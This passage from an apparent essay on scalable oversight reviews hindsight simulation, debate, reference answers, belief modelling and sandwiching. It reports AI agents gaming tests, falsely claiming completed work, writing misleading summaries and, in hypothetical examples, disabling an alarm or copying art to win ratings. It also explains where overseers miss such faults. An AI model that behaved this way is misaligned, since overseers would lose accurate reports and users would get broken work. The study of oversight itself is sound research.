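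Suppose 100 research reports contain ten obvious errors and ten subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. Training then reduces each kind of error by the share that reviewers catch, which leaves one obvious error and nine subtle ones per 100 reports.

| Errors in 100 reports | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 10 | 1 |
| Subtle | 10 | 9 |
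| Caught by reviewers | 10 | 1.8 |
| Missed by reviewers | 10 | 8.2 |

Reviewers now find 82% fewer errors and might conclude that the work has improved about fivefold, when the true number of errors has only halved. The share of errors they miss has risen from 50% to 82%, but the number they miss has fallen from 10 to 8.2, so this kind of selection alone does not make the research worse. The research gets worse only if training also creates new subtle errors, as it does when the showy policy neglects B to improve A.

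Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect more undetected errors. Agents can produce far more research than people can check carefully, and reviewers may feel pressure to hurry. Agents also make mistakes that a human reviewer would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents may eventually design their own measures of success, too, and would then be choosing what their supervisors see. A flaw in such a measure would affect all later work that relies on it.

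In most sciences, later experiments expose many mistakes that reviewers missed. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research cannot rely on this, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead developers to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

Their paper is an argument and reports no experiment. As evidence that current models make such errors, they cite the developers' own coding tests. On impossible tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. But the testers knew the tasks were impossible, which made these failures easy to count. Bowkis and colleagues concede that many errors of this kind are still relatively easy to catch, but they expect catching them to get harder as agents take on work that is harder to verify.

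*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports a more optimistic result for ten known failures that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure. In these cases the supervisor can observe something close to the outcome it wants, although the paper warns that these measures are only proxies for how a model behaves in use. It also cautions, citing Bowkis and colleagues, that its results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

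## Can the supervisor be given the information it lacks?

In the job example, the problem disappears once the rater can see B. A rater who sees both parts gives the careful and showy policies their true average scores, 0.48 and 0.20, so training favors the careful policy. Several methods try to ensure that the supervisor knows at least what the student knows. They draw the missing information from later events, an answer somebody already has, a rival model, or a model of what the rater believes.

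### Seeing everything is not enough

Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Eliciting latent knowledge*, wrote two essays in 2016 about what such a supervisor would need, *Adequate oversight* and *The informed oversight problem*, and returned to the question in *Informed oversight* (2019). He imagined the overseer as a person working with many copies of an earlier AI agent to train the next one.

The case for a better-informed overseer depends on the tower property of conditional expectation. Let X be everything the agent knows when it acts, including the action. If the overseer also knows X and rates each action with a best estimate of its true value, then the average rating given X equals the average true value given X.

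The overseer may misjudge any single action, but the agent can't exploit these errors because, given what the agent knows, no action has an expected rating above its expected value.

The agent's reasoning can violate the condition, because working out what to do adds to X. Christiano's example is an agent asked for original art that copies an obscure picture instead. The agent knows which picture it copied, but an overseer who knows far more about art might have to search through every existing picture to find it. Suppose 1% of the pictures submitted are copies, copies are worth 0 and originals 1, and the overseer can't tell them apart. A calibrated overseer rates each picture 0.99, so an agent that has just copied one can expect a rating of 0.99 for a picture worth 0.

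A cleverer overseer doesn't always help. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes an agent that is supposed to output a random string. The agent could pick a random x, put 111 in front of it, apply a function O whose outputs look random, and output the result. An overseer who sees only the string can't tell that the agent did this. Showing the overseer the agent's reasoning as well would solve the problem, but only if the overseer understands how that reasoning works, and the article treats a solution that doesn't depend on this as preferable.

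Christiano's later example concerns an agent that defends a computer system. The overseer could watch every bit that crosses the network and still learn almost nothing, since harmful traffic can look innocuous. If the agent is rewarded whenever the overseer concludes that no attack took place, it can get the same reward by disabling the alarm as by stopping the attackers. Giving the overseer the agent's training data wouldn't be enough either, because training has adjusted the agent to exploit patterns in that data that the overseer may not find. The overseer has to know the facts that the agent has worked out. This requires much more than access to the agent's data, but less than understanding everything about the agent.

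Christiano argues against giving a low rating to every action the overseer doesn't understand. Some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, so an agent limited in this way would lose out to agents without the limit. There is also no clear class of fully understood actions, because every action has consequences that nobody has traced. Asking the agent to explain itself helps only partly, since the overseer sometimes needs to hear why an action is bad. Taylor et al. (2016), who list informed oversight among eight research topics, nevertheless define it as training a system to act in ways that help an overseer assess its performance accurately.

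William Saunders proposes a different remedy in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*. If a check catches forbidden actions only occasionally, the overseer can make the penalty inversely proportional to the chance of detection. When copying gains the agent 1 point and the check catches one copy in 1,000, a penalty above 1,000 makes copying lose points on average. But if the chance of detection were one in a million, 100,000 copied pictures would all go undetected about 90% of the time, so the agent would probably never be penalized in training. A check that caught one copy in 1,000 but also wrongly flagged one original in 1,000 would, on average, punish honest work as heavily as copying. No penalty is large enough for a true blind spot, where the chance of detection is zero.

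### Rating after the outcome

The user with the broken database learned the truth by restarting the server. A supervisor who waits for such an outcome before rating learns what the agent's summary left out, but real outcomes can take months, and some would harm the people involved. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to simulate the outcome instead.

The method starts from the observation that people who rate advice on the spot are partly rating a prediction. A customer told by a chatbot that a television has 8K resolution expects to enjoy it because of what the chatbot said. In the method, a simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy, a separate simulation supplies the result, and the customer rates the service only after seeing that result. Since the simulation can run without the conversation in its input, overselling the television no longer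 improves the predicted result.

Their main experiment is set in a shop with ten kinds of product. In each conversation the chatbot sees three options, each with a price and eight features, and the customer has to ask about the features. Buying nothing is worth 0 to the customer, and a product that fails their requirement is worth −1. A suitable product is worth the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so someone who pays $1,500 when $1,200 would have been enough gets 0.8. A 70-billion-parameter model played the customer and simulated the outcomes, and the chatbots trained on 10,000 of its comparisons.

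With on-the-spot ratings, a 7-billion-parameter chatbot ended with a satisfaction score of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its true value to customers was −0.71. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction was 0.41 and the true value rose to 0.18. When the chatbot's own underlying model replaced the large simulator, the true value was still 0.12, although this model simulated outcomes less accurately.

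Liang and colleagues also tested two newer chatbots on 200 people. After buying a product, participants learned whether it met their requirement and could then keep or return it.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
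| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, people could hardly tell the two apart. The differences afterwards are large, but the study used only ten shopping scenarios with replies written in advance, so the very small p-values (4 × 10⁻⁸ for the true value) are weak evidence of how much results would vary in other scenarios. All the training feedback came from a model, so the human study shows that people did better with the resulting chatbot, but not whether people's own hindsight ratings would work as well for training.

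How far ahead should the simulation look? Liang and colleagues prove that, if later rewards count for less by a factor γ per step, stopping after N steps changes the difference in value between two courses of action by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward)/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50, compared with a possible total of 10. The limit is reassuring partly because discounting gives a disaster on step 100 almost no weight.

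Simulation can stop an agent from overstating its work, but a more serious limit is that it can't supply a fact the simulator lacks. In the shop, a list of features settles whether a purchase was a good one. But in the job example, a simulator that sees only A and assumes B succeeds half of the time would report a good outcome for half of the jobs in which A succeeds. The average scores would be 0.30 for the careful policy and 0.50 for the showy one, the same as before.

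Separating the simulator from the agent is also harder outside a shop. The chatbot can't change the televisions, but a coding agent writes the files whose effects the simulator would have to predict. Even if the summary were left out, the agent could still influence the simulator through those files.

Judging by real outcomes avoids the simulator's errors, but the rater may still miss the same problems. If the defender of the computer system has disabled the alarm, a month of undetected attacks looks the same as a month without attacks. Christiano objects to judging by results because the agent may know why an action only seemed to work. Hindsight therefore helps most when someone the agent can't influence can see the outcome, such as a database table that turns out to be missing when the server restarts.

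### Reference answers

A grader who has the correct answer can compare a response with it instead of solving the problem. Developers usually grade mathematics and other questions with known solutions this way, and language models that act as graders also benefit from having the answer.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 as a grader on a small set of mathematics questions. GPT-4 graded wrongly in 14 of 20 cases with an ordinary prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference answer. GPT-4 wrote the references itself, before it saw the answers it had to grade, so it gained no outside information. It could already solve many of the problems, but the answers it was grading had misled it. As in hindsight simulation, part of the benefit came from forming a judgment where the student could not influence it.

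References from better-informed people help further. In *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick and colleagues found that a small Qwen model with good references agreed with human annotators more closely than the much stronger GPT-4o did with machine-written ones. For this kind of grading, better information made up for the smaller model's lack of ability.

A reference answer helps only if somebody already has the answer, and for a superhuman system's most valuable work, nobody does. References are also incomplete. A grader who compares only final answers will accept a correct number reached by a faulty argument, and a grader given one example repair for the broken database might reject a different repair that works. If the reference is wrong, every grader who uses it makes the same mistake, so adding graders won't reveal it.

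Developers can still use references to train a grader on problems with known answers and hope that it generalizes to harder ones. They then face the same problem as with the two reporters in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which give the same answers wherever people can check.

### Debate over a hidden text

When nobody has written down the answer, a second model with the same information can argue against the first. Suppose a judge sees coin A showing 1, and two debaters see both coins. One argues that Y is 1 and the other that Y is 0. The honest debater only has to show the judge coin B. The judge then knows everything relevant without examining the rest of the evidence.

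Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) built this arrangement in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading test based on long stories, and each had one right and one wrong answer. Only the debaters had the story. They could quote from it, and software marked each quotation that appeared in the text. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one, which closes 70% of the gap to perfect accuracy. Model judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%. Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive without retraining them, by generating several versions of an argument and keeping the most convincing one, or by revising drafts in response to criticism. This made judges more accurate, which suggests that under these rules it was easier to argue persuasively for the truth than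 for the wrong answer.

A judge could also consult a single expert, so researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which one model that has the text argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong. Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy in every type of task. But consultancy is a weak comparison, because no one opposes a consultant who argues for the wrong answer. Compared with a judge answering alone, which is a stricter test, debate helped reliably only when the debaters had an article the judge could not see. Stronger debaters also raised the judges' accuracy, though less than in earlier work.

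A verified quotation can give a judge a missing fact, such as how coin B landed. But a judge who misunderstands the rule needs an argument, and the opposing debater can offer a wrong one that sounds just as good. Software can't mark a step of reasoning as genuine the way it marks a quotation.

Later results give little reason to assume that the findings on hidden text extend to gaps in capability. In a 2026 study that relied on differences in general capability, Carro and colleagues report that people corrected their judgments through debate but weaker AI models did not. This result is encouraging for human judges, although the people in such experiments judge today's models on questions with known answers. It is also a reason for caution about experiments that use a weak model in place of a person.

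A dishonest debater can break a false claim into so many steps that the honest debater knows there is a mistake but can't find it with a reasonable amount of computation. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) presents a form of debate in which the honest debater can win using about as much computation as its opponent. The proof requires the argument to be stable, roughly in the sense that small errors in judging its parts don't change the conclusion. It is not yet known whether the arguments that matter for real oversight have this property.

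The hidden-text results are fairly relevant to the coding agent. A critic with access to the full record could have pointed to the code that discarded every database command, and a rater who knows some programming could have confirmed it. No debater could have quoted evidence of the missing tables, because the record contained none until the user restarted the server. Debate only gives the judge evidence that a debater already has, so when neither debater has it, someone still has to run the check.

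### Correcting for what the rater believed

A developer could interpret the ratings differently instead of informing the rater. In an early experiment on learning from human feedback, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching a video sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when it was only in front of it, so the robot learned to put the hand there. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, point out that these ratings could still be used to teach the right behavior. If the developer knows that the rater believed the hand had grasped the ball, the approval is evidence that grasping is good, and training can reward grasping.

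The earlier theory by Lang and colleagues required a probability for every possible run, which no real person has and no developer could write down. Lang and Forré work with features, such as "the hand holds the ball". A run contains each feature i to some true degree λᵢ, the rater believes it is present to degree εᵢ, and the rater values it at rᵢ. Then

true return = Σ λᵢrᵢ and believed return = Σ εᵢrᵢ.

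The developer knows the beliefs and the ratings, solves for the values rᵢ, and puts them into the first formula.

This can fail when what the rater sees has too little variety. In the job example, let u be the value of a job in which both parts succeed and v the value of one in which only A does. The feedback was ambiguous because the rater's score for a visible success in A fixed only the average of u and v, at 0.5. If the rater is also shown a single demonstration in which both parts visibly succeed, it gives a score of 1, so u = 1 and therefore v = 0. Training can then use these values to score every job, including those on which the rater never saw B.

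Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when no ambiguity remains, and prove a sufficient condition for it. Every run's true features must be a weighted sum of the features that the rater believes in after the various observations. Write each list of features as (both succeed, only A succeeds). Then

(0, 1) = 2 × (0.5, 0.5) − (1, 0),

and the same weights give the value of a job in which only A succeeds, 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0. The rater never has to witness such a job. The developer needs well-chosen observations that between them span the possibilities.

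The method is sensitive to mistakes about the rater, though. Suppose the rater believes B succeeds 80% of the time, while the developer still assumes 50%. The rater then gives a visible success in A a score of 0.8. The developer solves 0.5 + 0.5v = 0.8, gets v = 0.6, and concludes that a job with wrong results is worth 0.6. The careful policy now scores 0.48 + 0.12 × 0.6, or about 0.55, and the showy one scores 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.68, so the original failure returns.

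Lang and Forré accept that nobody can exactly specify a person's beliefs or even their list of features. They therefore look for a richer model that covers the true one, meaning it can represent every combination of values and ratings the true model allows. If the richer model is also complete, the developer can use it in place of the true one.

Adding features to a model makes it more likely to cover the rater's view but less likely to be complete, as their example with a two-by-two grid illustrates. A movable hand can press a button, and the rater looks at the grid from below, so the top and bottom rows look the same. A model that gives every position its own value covers the rater's simpler view, but it leaves an ambiguity because adding 1 to the value of pressing in one arrangement and subtracting 1 in its upside-down mirror image changes none of the ratings. The ambiguity disappears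 if the developer knows that only pressing can earn a reward and also assumes that the rater doesn't care which way up the scene is. Each added feature is another unknown that ratings or assumptions like this one have to determine.

For practical use, Lang and Forré suggest taking the features from a large pretrained model, whose internal representations may contain human concepts that a linear map can extract. They report no experiments. Under this proposal, the rater no longer needs to see B, but some model has to determine from the full run whether B really succeeded and report it honestly, which is the direct translator's task. A human simulator would also be useful, since half of the method is predicting what the rater believes. Confusing the two would defeat the purpose, because a system that reported the rater's beliefs as the facts would reproduce ordinary training on ratings.

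### Experts above, non-experts below

Testing any of these methods requires someone who knows the right answers but doesn't give them to the supervisor. Cotra (2021) proposed a way to arrange this in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Researchers choose a task at which a model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than a group of experts. The less capable group supervises the model using the method being tested, and the experts check the result. This is called sandwiching because the model's ability falls between that of the two groups. For instance, people without medical training could try to get good health advice from a model, and doctors could judge whether they succeeded.

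Bowman and colleagues (2022) tried a simple version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants answered difficult exam questions, or questions about a long story under a time limit, while chatting with an unreliable model. They did substantially better than they did alone, and better than the model alone. So people could use the model's knowledge and still reject some of its mistakes. The study didn't train a model on the participants' answers.

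A reader who runs out of time lacks information, while a layperson facing a specialist exam may also lack understanding. Experimenters who want to learn about superhuman systems should report results for the two cases separately, because debate performs so differently in them. If designers keep adjusting a method until the experts approve, the experts' knowledge leaks into it, and sandwiching can make the method look better than it is. Holding back some expert-checked questions until the end prevents this.

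Sandwiching needs experts who can check the model's answers, so it can't directly test supervision beyond expert level. A method that lets laypeople supervise a model up to the standard of doctors may or may not let doctors supervise a model beyond that standard. Sandwiching is still quite useful because it can rule out methods that already fail on tasks experts can check.

### When the supervisor knows more again

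A supervisor who has seen the outcome, the reference answer or the hidden text may now know things that the student won't know when it is deployed. This brings back the imitation gap, though how much harm the gap does depends on how the supervisor uses the information.

In the two-door example, if the informed supervisor scores whole attempts by their results, training favors looking through the window first, because that scores higher than guessing. If the supervisor instead marks each action as right or wrong by asking "would I have done this?", looking always gets 0, because the supervisor never needs to look. Opening a door at random gets 0.5 on average. Demonstrations by the same supervisor would never include looking. Extra information is therefore safest when the supervisor judges results, and most likely to mislead when the supervisor writes the example answers or corrects individual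 steps.

The user who restarted the server could use what they learned to score the summary or to correct it. Giving the false summary a low score discourages the agent from writing such reports. But if the user rewrites the summary to say "the tables are still missing" and adds it to the training data as an example, the agent learns to announce the state of a database it hasn't checked, because its record contains no restart. A better example would have the agent restart the server, look for the tables and report what it found.
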